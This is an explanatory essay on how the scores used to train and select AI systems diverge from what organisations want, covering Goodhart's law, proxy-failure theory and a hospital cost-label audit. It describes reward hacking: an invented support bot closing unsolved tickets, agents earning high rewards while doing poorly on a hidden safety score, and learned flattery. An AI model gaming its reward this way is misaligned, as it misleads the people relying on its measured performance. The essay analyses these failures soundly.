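# When an AI system's reward differs from what the organisation using it needs

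## Goals, proxies and reward signals in an organisation

Developers train, tune and select AI systems using a score, such as the share of answers that users approve of or the number of tests a program passes. An organisation that uses such a system usually wants something harder to measure, and the system's score can rise while the organisation gets less of what it wants. AI researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when a system exploits a flaw in its score. Economists and management scholars have studied the same problem in people for much longer.

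In an invented example, a company that sells booking software to hotels puts a chatbot on its support page. The bot earns a point for each ticket it closes within ten minutes, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned points. Within weeks the average closing time has halved. Much of the gain comes from the bot sending a link to a help article, asking whether there is anything else, and closing the ticket when the hotelier, who is busy reading the article, does not reply. If the article doesn't help, the hotelier opens a new ticket and the bot closes that one quickly too, so one unsolved problem earns two points.

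The company's *organisational goal* is for hotels to get their problems solved and keep paying for the software, whether or not anybody measures this. The time taken to close a conversation is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The point per conversation is the *reward signal*, the number or label that developers train, tune or select a system to score well on. The proxy and reward signal are often the same quantity, but a manager may watch average closing time on a dashboard while the training code awards points using a ten-minute cut-off. An *outcome measure* is a later or more direct measurement of the goal that nobody has optimised the system for. The company could count the hotels that come back about the same fault within two weeks, or those that renew at the end of the year.

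Outcome measures are imperfect too. A hotel may renew only because switching is a nuisance. If the developers began to reward the bot for a low rate of repeat contacts, the company would need a different measure to check the bot's performance.

The bot learns by reinforcement learning. It acts and receives a number, and an algorithm adjusts the bot so that actions with high numbers become more frequent. Many other systems learn from supervised labels. Developers collect past cases, attach a label such as "repaid" or "defaulted" to each, and adjust the system until its predictions match. The label has the same role as the bot's reward, and it is just as easy to mistake for the goal it stands for. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that a label only makes the quantity of interest measurable, and that developers who treat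 the two as identical skip an inference, which may harm patients.

### From the goal to the result

Several steps lie between a goal and its outcome, and a gap can open at any of them. Someone picks a measure for the goal, developers turn the measure into a reward signal, the system learns a behaviour from the signal, and the behaviour affects customers and staff. Analytics India Magazine describes a shorter chain used by a safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: an ideal specification (the designer's wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). That chain ends with the system's behaviour, but an organisation also has to consider how the behaviour affects its customers and staff.

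The measure an organisation chooses can drift far from its goal. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an example, based on six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large American e-commerce company. One of the company's subsidiaries, CarCorp (a pseudonym), sold car dealers leads, which were the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. CarCorp wanted dealers to keep buying, and its project manager thought that better leads would achieve this. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some judged it by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team fell back on credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. People in the business believed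 that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team defined a good lead as one with a score above 500.

Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each substitution had a sensible reason, usually a lack of data. The company still halted the project because too many leads had scores between 476 and 525, where the models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. A business analyst later blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling one kind of low score from another. The analyst's explanation left out the original question of what makes a lead good for a dealer. This is only one project, and Passi and Barocas chose it because the work of formulating the problem was so visible in it, but they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company.

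Developers lose more information when they turn a measure into a reward signal. Chatbots are the standard example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements and use its predictions as the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such a reward as a compressed version of what people want, and identifies this compression as the cause of habits such as long-windedness, flattery and overfitting to benchmarks. A vendor can therefore ask people the right question and still train the model on a reward that predicts their answers poorly.

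The reward signal also doesn't specify how the system should earn it. Nobody told the hotel bot to close tickets on silent customers, but doing so was an easy way to collect points. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits small artificial test worlds in which an agent receives one reward while the experimenters keep a second, hidden score for safe performance. Even with no training on the task, leading models earned high rewards and did poorly on the hidden score. Training them directly on the reward raised the reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Because researchers designed these worlds to contain traps, the experiment is good evidence that this gap between reward and safety can arise, but weak evidence of how often it does in real workplaces.

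A system may behave exactly as its developers hoped and still produce a disappointing result. The bot might correctly explain how to undo a double booking, but the fix needs an engineer with a two-week backlog, so the hotel leaves. CarCorp could have sorted every lead correctly at the 500 mark and still lost dealers over price. Neither failure would appear in a transcript or a test score. To find such failures, the company needs to measure outcomes and estimate the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the system.

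### Why organisations use proxies at all

Rewarding the goal itself would be simpler, but organisations seldom can. One obstacle is delay, because a hotel renews only once a year and a developer tuning a bot wants a score for every conversation the same day. The company could also have an experienced support agent reread each conversation and phone the customer a week later, but it bought the bot to save that agent's time. CarCorp had identified a better measure than credit scores but could not get it because dealers had little reason to report their decisions.

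Some goals also cannot be measured directly, however much an organisation spends. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a school that wants "academic success" and a hospital that wants "quality of care". Neither appears in any database, so the school counts graduations and the hospital counts readmissions.

An organisation may also have no single goal to measure. At the hotel-software company, the finance department wants cheap support, the product team wants to hear about faults, and the sales team wants customers to be happy at renewal time. Measuring the time taken to close a support request lets them all proceed with the project without resolving these differences. But when that number improves, they can still disagree about whether anything got better.

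### Who sets the target

The vendor that trains a model chooses the reward signals, usually for many customers rather than a particular one. An organisation that buys the model inherits those choices and can rarely inspect them.

The organisation then adds its own targets when it configures the product. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the written prompt as a proxy for the user's intention. That intention includes constraints that seemed too obvious to mention and options the user has already ruled out, but the agent follows the prompt, which conveys only part of it. If a manager instructs a well-trained bot to resolve tickets as fast as possible, the gap between the instruction and what the manager intends arises after training is over.

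Choosing between products is also optimisation, even if nobody retrains anything. Suppose the company tries five bots for a month and buys the one with the shortest closing time. It gets the bot that scores best on closing time, along with whatever behaviour produced that score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, analyse a simpler case, in which a decision-maker accepts every option that clears some threshold on a metric. The threshold alone creates what they call selection pressure, without any change to how the options work.

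Many firms apply this pressure continually through A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the version that does better on some measure. An A/B test is a form of randomised trial, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The result is good evidence about what changed the measure, but not about whether the measure is a good proxy. A firm that keeps the version that closes tickets faster in every test will accumulate ways of closing tickets fast, unless it also sets guardrail metrics that a winning version must not worsen.

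Managers and staff have targets too, because their employers increasingly judge them on how much they use AI. In 2026 some technology workers began "tokenmaxxing", or deliberately using more tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Fortune (2026) reported that an employee at Meta had built a leaderboard that ranked roughly 85,000 workers by tokens consumed, and that their total passed 60 trillion in 30 days. Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several of them worried that managers were watching it anyway. Amazon later shut its own leaderboard, and in October it revised its guideline for software engineers. It now tells them that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026)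 reported that the company is keeping the metrics despite conceding their flaws.

Press reports of this kind cannot establish how much of the usage was padding. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the text of every query that employees of a large medical-device company in China put to its internal AI assistant. Fewer than 15% of employees tried the assistant in its first month. The company then required about 5,000 of them to submit 200 queries a month, with a fine for those who repeatedly fell short. Another 31% of employees used the tool for the first time in the following month, so the mandate partly worked. But 12% of active users stopped at exactly 200 queries, 95% submitted no more than 220, and activity surged towards the end of each month. About 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

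After complaints, headquarters halved the target. Some branches treated its memo as an order and switched, while others waited for confirmation, so Gong and colleagues could compare the two groups. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Judged by AI use alone, the change would have looked like a setback. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because branches that switched early may have differed in other ways, but sales in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Sales figures exist for only about 500 employees, and the effect on everyone else's work is unknown.

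### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

The usual name for this pattern, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for lifting direct controls on lending. It broke down within a couple of years. Similar relationships failed in other countries at about the same time, and they almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had adopted as its indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, Goodhart half-jokingly remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control.

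The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one. Goodhart's law describes the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. How badly a given proxy fails depends on conditions such as how hard people optimise for it. Machine learning optimises hard by design. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that training consists of improving a chosen measure, which makes the measure a target by definition.

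Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which collected cases of organisations rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. Goodhart described a regularity that held until the authorities relied on it, whereas many of the rewards Kerr described had never matched the behaviour the organisation wanted. Closing time may be an example of Goodhart's problem, if quick human agents used to be the good ones, while token counts look more like an example of Kerr's.

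Boettger and Greer (1994) disagree that it is folly. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argue that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A police department, for example, may need its officers to do a good deal of what amounts to social work. On this view, a mismatch between the reward and the stated goal is not necessarily a mistake. The hotel-software company might deliberately reward its bot for speed because it wants the bot to handle the easy questions quickly and human agents to handle the rest. The company would still have to find out whether hotels with hard questions ever reach those agents.

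## When raising a proxy lowers the goal

Boettger and Greer think a company should sometimes deliberately reward its bot for speed, but the company can still reward speed too much. Faster replies help hotels up to a point, after which each further gain in speed does more harm, by leaving problems unsolved, than good. This is *overoptimisation*: raising a proxy past the point where further gains lower the goal it stands for. Whether it happens depends on what connected the proxy to the goal and how strongly the system optimises the proxy.

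### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. An imperfect score partly reflects luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. In the hotel-software company's trial of five bots, the winner probably had an easy month as well as a good design.

*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where nobody has checked its relationship to the goal. Among human agents who take five to fifteen minutes over a ticket, the faster ones may well solve more problems, but that is little evidence about a bot that closes tickets in twenty seconds. The failure can happen because the company's understanding of the relationship only roughly fit ordinary cases, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers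 designed it for.

In *causal* failure, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Busy hotels log in often and also tend to renew, but daily reminder emails could raise logins without changing renewals. This can happen even when people understand the original relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind farm with so many windmills that they alter the wind speeds its planners relied on.

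*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. A vendor that knows the company will buy the fastest bot can tune its demo to close tickets early. In the usual example, which may be untrue, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras for the reward. According to Campbell's law, the more a number is used in social decisions, the more people corrupt both the number and the process it is meant to measure.

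### How much of a high score is luck

Regressional failure is the easiest of the four to calculate. Let V be an option's true value relative to the average, N the noise in its score, and P = V + N the score. Suppose V and N are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The task is to predict V from P.

Take a number b and consider the remainder V − bP. Its covariance with P is var(V) − b(var(V) + var(N)), which equals zero when b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)). With normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so once b has this value the score carries no information about the remainder, which averages zero. The best prediction is therefore bP:

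E[V | P = p] = p · var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variance of the scores, a selected option's true lead over the average should be about half its measured lead. A bot that finishes the trial 20 points above average should turn out about 10 points better than average. If luck contributes three times as much variance as real differences, the bot should turn out only 5 points better.

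Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. So if managers choose the bot with the best trial results and it does worse in its first quarter, the drop alone does not show that anyone gamed the trial.

But the fraction is always positive, so a higher score still predicts a higher value. This kind of noise reduces the gain from selection but does not lower the goal, so the company should still buy the top scorer.

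That reassurance depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that, in the distributions it studied, optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier by comparison.

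These results mostly treat the error as independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. In the case they call benign, the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. The expected goal then keeps rising with the proxy, although the correlation between goal and proxy fades among the top scorers. In another case they constructed, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the expected goal down to its minimum. A bot that closes every ticket unread would be an example, because it would have an enormous score and no value.

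### Ten units of effort

Raising a proxy can also lower the goal without noise or cheating, because effort is scarce. Suppose the company measures its support team's speed, and the team has ten units of effort to divide between speed (s) and quality (q). The team's value to hotels is s times q, since an answer is worthless if it solves nothing or never arrives.

| Speed s (the proxy) | Quality q | Value s × q |
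| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy increases with each row of the table, while value rises and then falls to zero. Because q is 10 − s, value equals s(10 − s), which peaks at s = 5.

The company would find this hard to notice. If its teams had only ever worked at speeds between 1 and 4, its records would correctly show that faster teams always did better. Comparing value with its starting level wouldn't help much either, because value falls below the original 16 only once speed passes 8. At a speed of 7, each further increase in speed lowers value, but the company can still truthfully report an improvement since launch.

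### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the same problem with any number of attributes. In their model, a human acts on the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The human's utility U depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, where C is a constraint function that also rises with each attribute. Every attribute has a lower bound. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. U, C and the proxy are all continuous. The robot may take any route through the feasible states, provided the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

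Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. In the ten-unit example, this means quality goes to zero.

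Such a state need not be bad, because the missing attributes may matter little. The paper's main theorem therefore adds a condition, compactness. For every level of utility u, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u must be closed and bounded, ignoring the lower bounds on the attributes. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that either violates C ≤ 0 or has utility below u. The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if optimisation can make true utility arbitrarily low, meaning that for any u, any such proxy and any missing attribute, there is a threshold B such that, if the attribute's lower bound is below B, true utility eventually falls to u or less.

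Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each attribute adds less and less utility relative to its cost as it grows, with the ratio tending to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with an invented content feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of the four in the proxy. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Whichever two they choose, the designers eventually end up worse off than when they started.

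In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about missing attributes but argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong.

Compactness is too weak a condition because the damage depends on how far the attributes missing from the proxy can fall. Neth considers two features, x and y, that cannot go below zero. Their value is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x alone leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the value from 6 to 4.25 if both features start at 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why the value falls in only one of them.

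This condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a floor, and proxies can surely fail even where there is a limit to how bad things can get. The hotel-software company, for example, cannot lose more than all its customers.

Neth prefers two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. The ten-unit example meets both conditions, because value is highest at five and five, and with no quality it is zero, below the starting value of 16. Neth's example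 that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 meets only Minimal Balance.

### Whether failure is inevitable

These results support the claim that people end up worse off if a system optimises a fixed proxy as far as possible and can trade away something the proxy omits that they would badly miss. They do not show that every proxy fails. Minimal Balance plausibly holds for most organisations, because few measure everything that matters. Actual Balance is a stronger assumption, and a critic needs it to argue that a company would have been better off without its bot. An organisation whose support was already terrible may gain even from a crude proxy.

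The theorems also concern the long run. Neth points out that they don't specify how fast things get worse, and that a system with limited control over the world may never drive the missing features to their minimum. For example, a bot that can only choose between approved replies has less room to sacrifice quality than one that can close tickets and issue refunds.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Yet for any amount of information, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It establishes that a suitable proxy and degree of constraint exist, but somebody still has to find them.

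Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that regressional failure is unavoidable when the metric is inexact. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim later called regressional and extremal failures mistakes that should be avoidable, while agreeing that regressional failure is inescapable for anyone who optimises without constraint. It is useful for an organisation to ask whether its own proxy will still track its goal when optimised as hard as it plans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation in past data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal, so people need to validate a proxy under the selection and interventions it will guide.

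### What economists already knew about employees

Economists worked out much of this for human workers decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why most employees receive a fixed wage when standard theory held that employers should pay for measured performance. They argued that a bonus directs a worker's attention as well as increasing effort. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers on piece rates may produce more items of worse quality.

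Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, care or good advice. They assume that the builder has a single stock of attention to divide, will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and produces nothing of value if the unmeasured part gets no attention. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the builder's attention to punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide attention as the owner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who does not mind financial risk. A goal of speed times quality has the same property, since no amount of speed makes up for zero quality.

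Zero is an extreme case. In a more general version, with a measured task 1 and an unmeasured task 2, the best bonus rate is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on task 1 and task 2. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on it. The bonus should be smaller when the tasks compete for attention, which makes C₁₂ positive, and larger when doing one makes the other easier, which makes C₁₂ negative. If a company knows that its bot's fast replies also help to solve problems, it has good reason to reward speed heavily.

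Studies of electronics companies, which Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. The theory predicts this, because employees can work under weaker incentives. But this is a correlation, and other theories also explain why firms employ people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks by how easily the employer can measure them. One worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, and another does the rest under weak ones. This gives some support to splitting easy and hard questions between the bot and human agents, as long as someone other than the bot decides which questions are hard.

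The fixed wage is harder to apply to AI. A builder on a fixed wage still works and follows instructions, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm that receives the same reward for everything learns nothing. The nearest equivalent is probably to take a language model that already answers questions competently and train it only lightly on closing time, or not at all.

The reminder emails illustrate a related problem. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) analyses contracts that base pay on something other than the employer's objective. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even from workers who do not mind risk. A measure can correlate well with value and still respond differently to effort. Across hotels, logins may track renewals closely, but an employee with a bonus for logins will look for the easiest way to produce logins. The company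 therefore needs to know whether the actions that raise logins also raise renewals, which it cannot establish from a correlation between the two in its records.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

An employer could avoid all these problems by writing a contract that specified the right reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of every contingency, and covering even the ones they foresee costs money. They also have to leave out some things that no known technique can teach a system to recognise, much as contracts leave out some things that a court could not verify. Designers may also leave a gap deliberately and plan to revise the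 reward once they know more.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This is compatible with the limits of the theorems above, because an incomplete reward can be harmless.

People cope with incomplete contracts better than machines do, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover whose contract also leaves out vases would walk around it. Law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things, and the mover would expect to pay for any damage, lose work or feel ashamed.

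They argue that AI systems will need a way to draw on such outside norms, and that a fixed list of norms will not be enough. For example, if the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, the mover should perhaps ignore the vase. Since 2018, language models have learned much about such conventions from human text, which weakens the contrast with the robot. But knowing that a customer would object to having an unsolved ticket closed does not help much if training has rewarded closing it.

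### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to put more of what matters into the proxy. If the company could score quality as well as speed and reward the two multiplied together, the ten-unit problem would disappear. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results apply to any proxy that omits even one attribute, so a company that measures nine attributes out of ten may only concentrate the damage on the tenth.

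Measurement also costs money. Finding and pursuing the true goal is worthwhile only if it costs less than what Neth calls the *ideal proxy loss*, which is the highest achievable value minus the value reached by maximising the proxy. In the ten-unit example the loss is 25, all of the achievable value. In Neth's example with x and y it is about 2.4 out of 6.6, so an expensive measurement programme might not be worth its cost.

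An employer can add human judgement to assess work that no instrument measures. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, study bonuses that combine objective measures with a supervisor's assessment. When a bonus depends on judgement, the firm may be tempted to deny it to a worker who has earned it. They also find that better objective measures can sometimes justify more reliance on judgement, because such measures make the working relationship more valuable and so reduce the firm's temptation to cheat.

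A second approach is to keep the proxy simple and change it as circumstances change. At a speed of 2 and a quality of 8, a little more speed adds four times as much value as a little more quality, so rewarding speed is right. At 5 and 5, a little more of either adds the same value. At 9 and 1, a little more quality adds nine times as much as a little more speed, so the company should already have switched to rewarding quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most, true utility keeps rising until too many attributes matter equally. The proof requires that the robot waste no resources and change the world slowly compared with how often the human intervenes. The human must also remain able to change the proxy.

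Neth objects that this requires knowing how much each attribute matters in each state, which amounts to measuring the true goal. An organisation that could do that would have little need for a proxy. In practice, a company would have to revise its reward using occasional, expensive evidence, such as follow-up calls to a sample of hotels, and some revisions would come late.

The company could instead forbid the system from worsening anything outside the proxy. If the attributes the proxy leaves out stay constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Guardrail metrics are a partial version of this, since they protect only what somebody measures. They can also be too strict. The ten-unit team starts with a quality of 8 and no spare effort, so a rule that quality must never fall would keep value at 16. A floor of 5 would allow the full 25, but the company would already have to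 know the trade-off to choose that floor.

The least demanding remedy is to optimise less. A company can train its bot only briefly on closing time, or stop when results start to get worse. As Neth notes, stopping at the right moment requires knowing only whether the true goal is rising or falling, not by how much. If the company stops too early, it misses some improvement, and even the direction can be hard to see. With annual renewals, a bot could pass its best speed in March and the loss might not show up until the following winter. If a competitor cut its prices in the meantime, the company would also have to work out whether the bot or the lower prices had driven the hotels away.

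## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The hotel-software company can find out that its bot has become too fast only if it records something besides speed. Hospitals already record patients' illnesses as well as the cost of their care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used one hospital's records to check a commercial risk score that helped the hospital decide which patients should get extra care. The hospital wanted to find people with serious health needs, but the developers had trained the score to predict spending. Although it predicted spending well, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

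Nobody gamed this score. The trouble came from the label, so it was there from the first day of use.

### How the score chose patients

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex health needs. Patients get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, in the hope that closer attention will prevent emergencies such as a diabetic crisis that ends in hospital. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the people who would benefit most.

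Benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it, and nobody observes both. Health systems therefore assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, which lets developers predict need instead, an easier task. These developers used a patient's total medical spending in the coming year as the label. Like CarCorp's credit scores, the label was the last in a chain of proxies, with need standing in for benefit and cost standing in for need.

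Predicting cost had several advantages. Sicker people cost more on average, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Insurance claims already contain the cost figures, and Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that the figures need no cleaning. The rest of the industry used cost too. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A vendor that switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison.

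The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's claims, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received background information and a prompt to consider the programme.

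### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom they classed as White, all of them insured and in the hospital's care between 2013 and 2015. For the year each score was supposed to predict, they took the patient's costs from insurance claims and the patient's diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure from medical records. The developers had not used health as a label, so the researchers could use the medical records as a separate outcome measure.

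The audit tested *calibration*. A score R is equally well calibrated for two groups, with respect to some outcome Y, if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same risk score had roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A vendor that checked the score only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong with it.

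When Y is the number of active chronic conditions, the equation does not hold. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in mortality, according to earlier research that Obermeyer and colleagues cite. Several checks ruled out a large distortion of these comparisons from the programme improving the health of people with high scores.

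The score failed as a measure of health because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. The error ran in the same direction for a whole group, so it did not average out over thousands of patients as regressional noise would have tended to do.

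The audit could not show how much each possible cause contributed to the spending gap. Even people with insurance may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have good reasons to trust doctors less. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

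Several simpler checks would have missed the problem or suggested the opposite bias. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so a head count might have suggested that the score favoured them. They also cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, but they were much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Removing race from the inputs could not have helped, because the developers had already left it out. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes later guidance from Obermeyer's group, which advises looking at the variable an algorithm predicts instead of the variables it uses to predict it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect than other kinds.

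To estimate how many people the score left out, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection with no racial gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' recorded conditions, including ones that could not have been known when the score was calculated, so a better algorithm would not necessarily reach 46.5%.

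### Changing only the label

A separate experiment gives a more realistic idea of what a better algorithm could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. They differed only in what they were trained to predict, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

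| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but all three did reasonably well on the others. They differed much more in which patients they selected. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group, while that group's share of all spending fell by about a quarter. A hospital that compared the three on predictive accuracy alone could easily have thought the choice between them was unimportant.

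The chronic-conditions label also has a weakness, because it counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. The model underestimated risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when checked against a measure that also included blood tests. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) found that a model could predict diabetes better by correcting for poor access to care, but the correction relied on prior knowledge of how access affects diagnosis. If undiagnosed illness was also more common among the hospital's Black patients, the chronic-conditions label undercounted their needs, even though it selected more of them than the other labels did.

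### How much doctors corrected

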